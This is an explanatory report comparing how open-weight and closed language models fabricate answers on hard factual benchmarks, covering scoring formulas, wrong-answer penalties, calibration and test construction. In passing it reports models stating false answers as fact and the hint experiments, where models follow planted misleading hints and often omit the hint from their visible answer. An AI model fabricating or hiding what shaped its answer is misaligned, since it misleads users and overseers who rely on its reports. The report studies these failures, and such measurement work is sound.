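# How Open and Closed Language Models Fail on Hard Factual Questions

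## What is being compared?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to look things up. When a model lacks the fact needed to answer a question, it may respond with "I don't know" or with a false answer that reads just like a true one. Researchers mostly call such a false answer a hallucination, though fabrication is a plainer word. Models differ a great deal in how often they fabricate. Anyone can download some models, while others are available only as a service, and people choosing between the two groups would like to know which fabricates less.

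### One question, four outcomes

In November 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 hard factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) explains the test's grades with a question about the higher heating value of coal coke (roughly, the heat a given weight releases when burned), in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The correct answer is "24.8". "25" is partly correct, because it is accurate but too coarse, and "28.0 million Btu per short ton" is wrong. A reply that the model is "not certain of the exact value" without checking a table counts as declining to answer.

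The wrong answer is the troublesome one because nothing in it warns the reader. It has a unit and a decimal place, and only someone who looks the figure up will find that it is 13% too high. The models were told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so a model that fabricates on this test does so even though it could have declined.

Hedged answers are harder to classify, and tests grade them differently. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) presents an older test of 4,326 short questions that has no grade for partly correct answers and is strict about hedging. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. A reply that correctly names Wout Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too, "but I am not totally sure", is marked wrong. *HalluScore* (2026) counts a wrong answer given with stated doubt as an error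 but not a hallucination, since the model did not present it as fact. AA-Omniscience is lenient in at least one case, where a reply that disclaims knowledge and then suggests two names, one of them right, is graded as declining to answer. The same hedging can therefore make a model look bad on one test and harmless on another.

### Three senses of faithfulness

The word "hallucination" also covers failures that have little to do with hard factual questions. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides hallucinations into failures of factuality, where the text conflicts with facts about the world, and failures of faithfulness, where it conflicts with material the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of a faithfulness failure in which an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first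 Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model's summary says the regulator rejected it. The same paper notes that the field has several overlapping sets of terms and has not settled on one.

Faithfulness to real-world facts is what matters for hard factual questions. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can fail at this. It may contradict a known fact, such as by saying that 19 countries use the euro when the answer key says 20. Or it may invent something that nobody can check, such as the "chromoflare device" that one model listed among the great inventions of the twentieth century. Both are fabrications, and a short-answer test marks both as wrong.

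Measuring faithfulness to a supplied document requires a different kind of test. Vectara, which sells software for catching hallucinations, asks each model to summarize an article using only that article, then checks the summary with its own detection model. In late 2025, the detector found hallucinations in 3.3% of summaries by the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 13.6% of those by the far more capable Gemini 3 Pro. Vectara's own product is the only check on the summaries, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

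The third sense concerns whether a model's written reasoning discloses what produced its answer. Many current models write such reasoning before they answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models, then asked them again with a planted hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favors a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted option, another model read its reasoning and judged whether it acknowledged the hint. The share that did ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. These rates depend a good deal on the judge, since a second method of classifying the same cases put the overall rate at 82.6% instead of 69.7%.

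The hint in that experiment always points to a wrong option, so every answer that is counted is false, even for a model that scores 100% on faithfulness. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, had the second-best rate of the twelve, 84.9%. Yet on SimpleQA, without internet access, it got 16.8% of the questions right and 78.2% wrong, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It also failed on more than 10% of Vectara's summaries, so whether it is faithful depends on which sense of the word is meant.

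Closed models show the same unevenness. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, scored 15 of them on questions from memory, on questions with a search tool and on long answers that had to rest on a supplied document. Five of the fifteen, with accuracy in percent as of December 2025:

| Model | From memory | With search | From a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
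| o3 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 | 60.0 | 69.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 58.3 |

OpenAI's o3 beats Gemini 2.5 Flash by 26 points when answering from memory but loses to it by 34 when answering from documents. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* compares 37 models of the GPT-5 generation. It gives o3 only 49 out of 100 for avoiding factual hallucinations but 100 for avoiding "faithful" ones, even though o3 did badly at avoiding the latter on FACTS. The two teams probably tested different things, since the Hong Kong score also covers following instructions and getting the format right.

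### What makes a question hard

A question can be hard for a language model without requiring much thought. The coal coke question requires none, because the model only has to recall a figure from a reference table.

Rarity is a large part of the difficulty. Models often fail to retain facts from their training text about obscure people, places and things, which researchers call tail entities. For their memory test, Cheng and colleagues started from questions that many users ask, picked the least common topics among them, and kept only the questions that five downloadable models all got wrong. Two examples are "Who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*?" and "What is the boiling point of triphosgene?" Every answer is in Wikipedia, which nearly all developers are thought to train on, so the models had very probably been trained on these facts and still could not produce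 them.

Jackson and colleagues instead made their questions difficult by requiring specialized knowledge of law, health, software and other fields that only an expert should have. They also asked for exact dates, names and numbers, so a general understanding of the subject is not enough. A model trained on a lot of text about coal might estimate that the heating value of coke is somewhere in the twenties but still fail to give the exact answer, 24.8. The grader is even stricter with version numbers and marks "1.5" wrong if the answer key has "1.5.0".

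All this applies to answers from memory, when the model can use only what it learned in training. AA-Omniscience tests only such answers. With a search tool, the model can find a page and read the answer there. GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% on the FACTS memory questions and 67.9% on the search questions. The two sets contain different questions, so the difference does not measure the effect of search, but it is large enough to suggest that search makes up for a lot of missing knowledge. The strongest models have less missing knowledge to make up for. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led both lists with 78.9% from memory and 85.6% with search, according to Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on benchmarks.

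Memory still matters when search is available, because a model needs some knowledge to choose the right search terms. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article in which Artificial Analysis launched the test, gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that interprets MCP as "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing.

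### Open-weight and closed models

A model consists of parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. There are often many billions of them. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b or one of Meta's Llama models, has parameters that anyone can download and run. A closed model, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5 Opus, is available only through its developer's products or paid interface.

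Evaluators can find out more about a model when they have its weights. They can count the weights, whereas the size of a closed model is usually secret. Outsiders know that xAI's Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters only because Elon Musk said so, and Artificial Analysis has to leave the closed models out when it plots scores against size. Evaluators with the weights can also see a model's internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) tries to recognize false answers from those numbers. For most closed models, evaluators have only the output.

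The developer of a closed model decides whether customers see the model's reasoning, and sometimes the output leaves it out. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, looked at 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not, so someone who read only the answer would have missed it.

Results from open-weight models can be easier to repeat, because a downloaded file stays the same, while a company can change the model behind its service at any time. But this helps only evaluators who run the file themselves, and many rent open-weight models through an online service because the large ones need expensive hardware. Young did so in *Lie to Me*, and got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 where an earlier team had found 39%. Young's more explicit hints and looser definition of acknowledgment probably explain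 part of the gap, but Young also had to allow for the possibility that the rented model had changed in the meantime, which a local copy would have ruled out.

People use the label "open-weight" loosely, too. Young applies it to all twelve models but lists the size of one, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, as undisclosed. Anyone with the weights could count them, so this model may not be open-weight. It also has the lowest score, 39.7%, and without it the range begins at 56.3%.

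A model can be called open even if its training data are not public. For Liquid AI's LFM2 model of February 2026, the European Open Source AI Index's *LFM2* entry lists published weights but no data sources or training code. Fully open models, such as the OLMo series from the research institute AI2, come with data, code and weights, but they are exceptions. For most open-weight models, as for closed ones, outsiders cannot check whether a fact or a test question was in the training text.

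Open and closed models both go through pretraining and post-training. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text and takes in most of its facts. Post-training is everything after that, and it shapes how the model responds and when it declines to answer. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, a scoring system rates the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

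Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much intermediate text a model writes before it answers. Testers list each setting separately, so one model can fill several places in a ranking. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 held the top three places for accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test. It scored 79%, 78% and 77% at three effort settings.

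Total parameters are the usual measure of a model's size, but many models use only a fraction of them, called the active parameters, to produce each piece of text. Artificial Analysis' *LFM2.5-8B-A1B* page lists 8.3 billion total and 1.5 billion active parameters for that model, and gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion total and 5.1 billion active.

### Who knows more, and who guesses more

When a headline calls one model more truthful than another, the model may know more, or it may guess less when it does not know the answer. Different models often do best on these two measures. On AA-Omniscience in November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort shared first place for accuracy, with 39% of the questions right, while Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, got 16% right. But on the questions each model did not get right, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 81% of the time and Haiku 26%. Out of every hundred questions,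 GPT-5 therefore gave about 49 wrong answers and Haiku about 22.

The split remained in December 2026, on a version of the test with the easiest questions removed. Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, had the lowest rate of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, at 4%. The tiny LFM3-1.7B, which Artificial Analysis' *Liquid AI* page lists as open, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

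The two can also change by very different amounts within a single family of models. Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B* page reproduces Liquid AI's comparison of that model, released in May 2026, with its predecessor. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose only from 7.3% to 8.7%. The new model made up answers much less often, with wrong answers falling from 92.5% to 36.5% of the questions it did not get right.

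## How should a wrong answer count against an admission of ignorance?

Liquid AI's new model gave about 33 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with about 86 for its predecessor. How large an improvement that is depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that any single score over all questions has to assign some value to declining to answer. Accuracy counts declining the same as a wrong answer, while the share of wrong answers counts it the same as a right one.

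### The formulas

Suppose a model answers c questions correctly, p partly correctly and w wrongly, and declines to answer d. The total number of questions is N = c + p + w + d.

| Measure | Formula | Behavior that scores best | Result of always declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | Answering everything, however unsure | 0%, the worst possible |
| Wrong-answer share | w / N | Declining whenever in doubt | 0%, the best possible |
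| Hallucination rate | w / (w + p + d) | Declining whenever in doubt | 0%, the best possible |
| Precision | c / (c + p + w) | Answering only the surest questions | Undefined |
| Net score | 100 × (c − w) / N | Answering when more likely right than wrong | 0, the middle of the scale |
| F-score | 2c / (2c + 2w + d) | Answering even at fairly poor odds | 0%, the worst possible |

Accuracy gives full credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA. o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer most of the rest. o4-mini is the better model by accuracy, and Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who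 select models on accuracy end up encouraging them to guess.

The hallucination rate has the opposite weakness. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would get 0 / (0 + 0 + N) = 0%, better than the 4% of the best real model in December 2026. Its net score would be 100 × (0 − 0) / N = 0, which Jackson and colleagues concede would have placed it fourth among 36 models when AA-Omniscience came out. They think the problem rarely matters in practice, because the model that abstained most often in their tests still answered 42% of the questions, and the next answered 65%.

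Precision ignores declined questions, so a model that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 99 scores 100%. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has higher precision, but the second might match it if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. The researchers therefore want evaluators to report coverage (the share of questions a model answers) and risk (the share of those answers that are wrong), and to compare models at the same coverage.

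The F-score comes from SimpleQA, so its formula has no term for partly right answers. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) combined accuracy and precision into one number by taking their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. They also reported the score's flaw: a model can always raise its expected F-score by answering a question it is at least 50% sure of.

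The F-score can also reward a guess that is probably wrong. If a model answers a question it would otherwise have declined, with a chance q of being right, the score's numerator grows by 2q on average and its denominator by 1. The guess therefore raises the F-score on average whenever q is more than half the current score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so any guess with a better than 19% chance of being right would have helped it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored almost as well, at 35.0%, but gave 36 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with GPT-4o's 61. Their net scores (correct answers minus wrong ones) are much further apart, at −7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and −23 for GPT-4o.

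The term "hallucination rate" can also refer to different measures. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) uses it for w / N, the wrong-answer share. The paper tests a prompting method in which a model first lists the information a question requires, then rates its confidence in each piece, and declines to answer if the average is below 90%. Across eleven models and 817 multiple-choice questions on common misconceptions, the method lowered this rate from 13.1% to 8.9%. Under Artificial Analysis' formula, the same results would be roughly 100% and 42%. The first figure is so high because the models in the comparison group had to choose an option every time, so every question they missed was a wrong answer.

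### GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2

*GPT-5.5 hallucinates 3x more than MIT-licensed GLM-5.2* (oshrimpton, 2026), a June 2026 post on the forum Hacker News, compares a closed OpenAI model with an open-weight one from the Chinese company Z.ai. The linked blog article is mostly about whether ever bigger models are worth building. Its only hands-on test compares GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4 Pro on a single Python problem and does not include GPT-5.5. The claim in the headline is based entirely on hallucination rates from AA-Omniscience.

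Those rates come from the original version of the test, which v1.1 replaced in October 2026. Artificial Analysis reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) that GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% at its highest reasoning effort. GLM-5.2 had an accuracy of 25.1% and a hallucination rate of 28.1%. The threefold gap is between the two hallucination rates.

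GPT-5.5 did not answer 43 of every 100 questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 86% of those, or about 37. GLM-5.2 did not answer 74.9 correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 28.1% of those, or about 21. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives net scores of +20 for GPT-5.5 and +4 for GLM-5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) also reports +20 for GPT-5.5.

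| Per 100 questions | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5, half its answers withheld at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 57.0 | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| Wrong | 37.0 | 21.0 | 18.5 |
| Declined or partly right | 6.0 | 53.9 | 53.0 |
| Hallucination rate | 86% | 28% | 26% |
| Precision | 61% | 54% | 61% |
| Net score | +20 | +4 | +10 |

GPT-5.5 gave 1.8 times as many wrong answers as GLM-5.2 over the whole test, but when it did answer, it was right more often, 61% of the time against 54%. These precision figures count every remaining response as declined, because the number of partly right responses cannot be calculated from accuracy and hallucination rate alone. GPT-5.5 would still have the higher precision if some were partly right. Its precision would be 57% even if all six of its remaining responses were, and any partly right answers from GLM-5.2 would only lower that model's precision below 54%.

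The last column shows what would happen if half of GPT-5.5's answers were withheld at random. Zhang and colleagues note that random withholding reduces wrong answers as a share of all questions without improving any decision. It also reduces Artificial Analysis' rate. GPT-5.5 would then answer about as many questions as GLM-5.2 does, with more right answers, fewer wrong ones and a lower hallucination rate. A model can therefore get a low rate by declining often, even if it can't tell facts it knows from facts it doesn't.

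### What should a wrong answer cost?

The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, the same amount it adds for a right one. Wei and colleagues suggested leaving the size of the penalty open, which makes sense because the harm from a wrong answer depends on how it is used. To take an example from Kalai and colleagues, an invented meaning for an acronym does less damage than an invented capacity limit for an elevator.

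Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points, and "I don't know" scores 0. Per 100 questions, GPT-5.5 scores 57 − 37L and GLM-5.2 scores 25.1 − 21L. The two scores are equal when 31.9 = 16L, or L is about 2. At that penalty, both models score about −17, which is worse than the 0 scored by a program that only prints "I don't know".

GLM-5.2 is not the best of the three at any L. GPT-5.5 scores highest until L reaches about 1.5, where its score falls to zero. Above that, declining every question is best. GLM-5.2's score turns negative at about 1.2, and it overtakes GPT-5.5 only at 2.

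The value of L also determines which remedies for fabrication are worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues had models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers were inconsistent. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its net score rose from 5 to 28. It lost 7 right answers per 100 questions and avoided 30 wrong ones, which is worthwhile at any L above about 0.23. Şenol's method lost about 8 right answers and avoided about 4 wrong ones, on questions the models mostly got right anyway, so it is worthwhile only if L is about 2 or more.

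The tie between GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 depends on the assumption that each model behaves the same way whatever L is. AA-Omniscience's instructions don't specify how much better declining is than giving a wrong answer. If they did, a model could adjust how often it answers.

To see what the right adjustment is, suppose the model has a chance q of being right. If it answers, it gains 1 point with probability q and loses L points with probability 1 − q, so its expected score is q − L(1 − q). Declining scores 0. Answering is better when

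q − L(1 − q) > 0, so q(1 + L) > L, so q > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side of the last inequality is the confidence threshold, t. Solving t = L / (1 + L) for L gives L = t / (1 − t). With no penalty for errors, t is 0 and the model should always guess, as it should when scored on accuracy. The net score has L = 1, so t is 50%. A penalty of 2 gives a threshold of about 67%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%.

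In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, much as some exams announce a penalty for wrong answers. (For a threshold of 75%, their preprint prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Their 2026 experiments instead give t points for declining and nothing for a wrong answer, which they think is easier to understand. If declining earns 75% credit, guessing is worthwhile only when the model is more than 75% sure. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t points for a right answer and subtracts t for a wrong one, so at a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85. For a given threshold, all three scoring methods favor answering in the same cases.

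### Do models respond to the price?

Some studies have found that models hardly react when told the penalty for a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calls leading models "effectively penalty-blind". In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering even when a mistake lost them ten points or more, and their average scores fell far below zero. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

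Kalai and colleagues got a more encouraging result in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which declined more SimpleQA questions as the stated threshold rose. At L = 1, just telling the models the rule raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. But all four models still scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, so each would have scored higher there by declining every question.

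GPT-5-mini changed its behavior much more. When told that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess, it answered about 62 more questions out of every 100 and got about 6 more right. This raised its accuracy to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instructions. The models' accuracy ranking therefore depended on whether they were told to guess. Only about one in ten of GPT-5-mini's extra answers was right, so its usual caution was evidently justified.

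However, stating the rules both tells the model the penalty for a wrong answer and reminds it that it may decline. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several studies in which the reminder had more effect. In one, an instruction to decline when unsure made more difference than the size of the penalty. In another, Llama-3-8B stopped answering most questions when "I don't know" was offered as an explicit option. The reminder probably explains part of the improvement at L = 1, but it cannot explain why the four models declined more as the threshold rose.

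Training may eventually make the response more dependable. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method that teaches a model to follow whatever threshold the prompt sets. An earlier attempt by another team had produced much the same behavior at every threshold. For now, the tie at L = 2 describes how GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 behaved under one set of instructions, and we should not expect it to stay at that value under different ones.

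### Confidence and calibration

To follow the threshold rule, a model needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that the rule supplies only the incentive. A calibrated model's confidence matches its results, so it is right about 75% of the time when it is 75% confident, for example. Such a model gains points on average by answering when its confidence is above t and loses them by answering when it is below t. An overconfident model following the same rule will still answer questions it should have declined.

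Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. They asked OpenAI models for a best guess and a percentage confidence, and found that the models consistently overstated their confidence. They also asked each question 100 times and found that answers that came up more often were more likely to be right. For o1-preview, the frequency of an answer was roughly equal to its chance of being correct. The variation between a model's answers can therefore show uncertainty that its stated percentage does not.

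Evaluators can choose which answers to withhold using an estimate based on how much the meaning of a model's answers changes when it answers the same question repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues tried this with three open-weight models and three sets of factual questions. On average, about 85% of the answers they withheld would have been wrong. For the coin-toss version of GPT-5.5, the figure is only 39%. The models and questions differ, so the gap between these figures is not an exact measure of the benefit of choosing well, but it shows why coverage alone is a poor measure of judgment.

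Overconfidence remains common in newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models answering questions as agents, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Suppose such a model used its stated confidence to decide when to answer, and scoring gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −9 for a wrong answer. It would answer nearly everything, since 98% is above the 90% confidence needed to break even, and would lose about 0.8 points per question (0.82 − 9 × 0.18). Anthropic's Fable 5 was nearly calibrated in the easier part of the same audit and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

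Right-or-wrong grading treats an error made at 55% confidence the same as one made at 99%. If the model states its confidence, an evaluator can distinguish the two. Users can also choose their own threshold after the model answers, without specifying the stakes in advance. Someone checking a drug dose can discard every answer below 95%, while someone looking for ideas can keep them all.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines two common ways to score stated confidence, and a lower score is better on both. To get the expected calibration error, an evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1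 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A model can have zero calibration error and still not help a user choose which answers to keep. Suppose models A and B each get 6 out of 10 answers right. Model A gives 60% confidence every time. Model B gives 100% for five answers, all of them right, and 20% for the other five, one of which is right. Both have a calibration error of zero, but A's Brier score is 0.24 and B's is 0.08. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a user with a 75% confidence threshold must discard all of A's answers but can keep five correct ones from B.

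*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score to compare 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated random baseline despite reasonable accuracy. Because the test was small and gave the models options to choose from, its exact ranking is weak evidence of how the models would rank on open questions. The results still support reporting confidence separately from accuracy.

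Calibration error also doesn't measure how often a model fabricates. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always gives false answers with 0% confidence has no calibration error. A model that always gives right answers with 0% confidence has the largest error possible, even though it never fabricates. In many applications, users should never see the false answers, because some people ignore the confidence warning and read the answer.

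### The dispute over the hallucination rate

Defenders of the hallucination rate value it because it isolates the habit of guessing. A net score can rise because a model knows more, even if it guesses almost as freely as before. GPT-5.5's net score was 14 points above GPT-5.4's, and Artificial Analysis attributed most of the gain to knowledge and only a little to fewer hallucinations. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) treated the model's 86% hallucination rate as a real defect, since people want a model that passes on questions it can't answer. It went too far in calling GPT-5.5 more of a step backward than forward by that measure, because the rate was slightly lower than GPT-5.4's. But the rate was still far above Claude Opus 4.7's 36%, and users who rely on a model to admit ignorance have good reason to care about that difference.

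The main objection concerns the denominator, which counts only the questions a model gets wrong or declines. A commenter on oshrimpton's post, writing as aesthesia, compared two models that each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. One gets 50 right and declines 30, while the other gets 20 right and declines 60. The more knowledgeable model has the higher rate of fabrication, at 40% (20 of 50) compared with 25% (20 of 80).

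The formula can even penalize learning. If the more knowledgeable model learned the answers to 10 of the questions it declines, it would have 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 declined. Its hallucination rate would rise from 40% to 50%, even though it gave no more wrong answers than before.

Another commenter, grayhatter, replied that a model's willingness to make things up is useful to know when choosing one. But grayhatter also thought a rate of 25% was misleading for the less knowledgeable model when half the answers it gives are wrong. Grayhatter wanted evaluators to report how often a model answers and how often those answers are wrong. These two measures are much the same as the coverage and risk that Zhang and colleagues ask for.

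The denominators also contain different questions. A third commenter, in-silico, suggested that a model which gets all but the hardest questions right may have more trouble recognizing when it doesn't know the answers to the rest. If so, part of the gap between GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 comes from which questions each model failed. A fairer comparison of how often they guess would use only the questions that neither model gets right, but this requires results for each question, and only totals were published.

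A user's chance of getting a false answer equals (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate, with both measured on the questions that user asks. Suppose someone asks mostly easy questions, of which GPT-5.5 answers 95% correctly and GLM-5.2 answers 85% correctly, and suppose the hallucination rates from AA-Omniscience carry over. GPT-5.5 would give about 4 false answers per 100 questions (0.05 × 86), and so would GLM-5.2 (0.15 × 28.1), despite the threefold difference in their hallucination rates.

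The difference in hallucination rate would matter a lot to someone asking, without a search tool, about events after both models' training ended. The commenter sudosysgen raised this case in defense of the rate. Extra knowledge does not help with such questions, so accuracy is close to zero for both models and the hallucination rate nearly equals the user's risk of getting a false answer. If the AA-Omniscience rates held for these questions, GPT-5.5 would give about 86 false answers per 100 questions and GLM-5.2 about 28, and the "3x" in the headline would be right.

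## How are the tests built, and what can make them unfair?

The "3x" headline compares two numbers from a single test, which Artificial Analysis ran once on each model. Running such a test requires choosing the questions, wording the instructions, picking a grader and deciding whose servers to use. Any of these decisions can bias a comparison between an open-weight and a closed model, and they don't all favor the same one.

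### AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues first chose 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. These domains account for 44% of US wages, and many people in them already use language models. For each topic, the researchers collected official documentation and other well-regarded publications, using the most recent versions where they could.

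An automated agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 then wrote questions from these texts. Because the source text contains the answer, GPT-5 can write a question that it could not answer without it. The agent also revised its drafts. For example, it narrowed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to a Privy Council case decided in 2020, because many cases have addressed the subject. It discarded a question about the output of the Bingham Canyon copper mine as ambiguous. It also discarded one about the date the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, which has little to do with knowing Python.

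The researchers tried every question on models from many leading labs to keep the set difficult. The paper does not name these models or give the number that had to fail a question, so outsiders cannot tell which models the filter put at the greatest disadvantage.

Each model answers the 6,000 finished questions without tools. The prompt includes the topic and instructions to give only the answer and to admit ignorance rather than give a wrong answer.

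A second model, the grader, compares each reply with the answer key and assigns one of the four grades. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for this because it agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-5 and two open-weight models did. The grading prompt contains the question, the key and the reply, but not the name of the model that wrote the reply.

Some of the worked examples in that prompt conflict. A reply of 100.2 million is marked correct when the answer key says 100 million, but 28.1 million is marked only partly correct when the key says 28 million, because it gives more detail than the question requires. A third example accepts 1.75 for a height of 1.73 m, although the rule requires a match to the last significant figure. Such cases are probably too rare to change the rankings, but they could lead a new grader to interpret the rules differently from the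 old one.

Each model takes the test only once, but random variation between runs is a minor worry. When the researchers repeated the test ten times for a sample of models, the standard deviation of the net score was below 0.005. That figure must be on a scale from −1 to 1, so it equals less than half a point on the usual scale from −100 to 100.

Two weaknesses are harder to measure. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries such as the US and the UK. If Chinese developers, who make many of the strongest open-weight models, train on less of this material, their models are probably at a disadvantage. Jackson and colleagues also concede that GPT-5's wording may suit other GPT-5 models. Understanding a question better should make a model more accurate, but nobody has measured by how much.

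### Version 1.1

Artificial Analysis replaced the original test in October 2026 with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics. The company dropped questions that so many models now get right that they no longer separate good models from bad ones. It also removed 600 questions it had published, corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. The company warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

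Removing easy questions affects some measures more than others. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. Its net score is 40 and its hallucination rate is 50% (20 of the 40 it did not get right). Now remove 20 questions that it got right. Of the remaining 80, it gets 40 right and 20 wrong. Accuracy falls from 60% to 50% and the net score from 40 to 25, but the hallucination rate is still 50%, because it is calculated only from questions the model did not get right. A drop in a model's net score in October 2026 is therefore not evidence that the model got worse. Artificial Analysis makes the same point about its chart of old and new scores, in which most models' scores drop.

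The smaller test also makes the hallucination rate of the best models less precise. Claude Fable 5.2, at 79% accuracy, misses only about 630 of the 3,000 questions. With so few misses, sampling error alone is roughly four percentage points either way, so a difference of two or three points between models this accurate could be due to chance.

### SimpleQA

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024, is now mainly of historical interest, but newer tests use its grading and some of its questions. Wei and colleagues had people write each question, look at answers from four OpenAI models, and keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the work, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Toward the end, the team replaced one with GPT-3.5 so that some questions would be easy enough for small models.

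Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time and that someone could have found by the end of 2023. A second person answered it without seeing the first answer. The team kept a question only if the two answers agreed and their sources came from at least two different websites.

As a last check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions and disagreed with the key on 56. Wei and colleagues reviewed these by hand and found that the grader had wrongly rejected 15 good answers and the third person had made 13 mistakes. The other 28 disagreements came from faults in the questions, so the team estimated the error rate of the whole set at about 3%. One faulty question asked about an exhibition of John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which took place in both 2014 and 2015. This error rate hardly matters when the best model gets 43% right, as in 2024, but it would matter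 a great deal for ranking models that get 95% right.

### SimpleQA Verified

Repetitive questions were a larger problem in the set than wrong answers. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) counted 119 questions about when municipalities in Colombia were founded, presumably because a few writers had found an easy way to produce questions. A model trained on one good list of these founding dates would gain almost three points. The team, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, cut the set to 1,000 questions and tracked how Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at each stage.

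| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose publishers restrict AI companies' use of their sites | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve or remove conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
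| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
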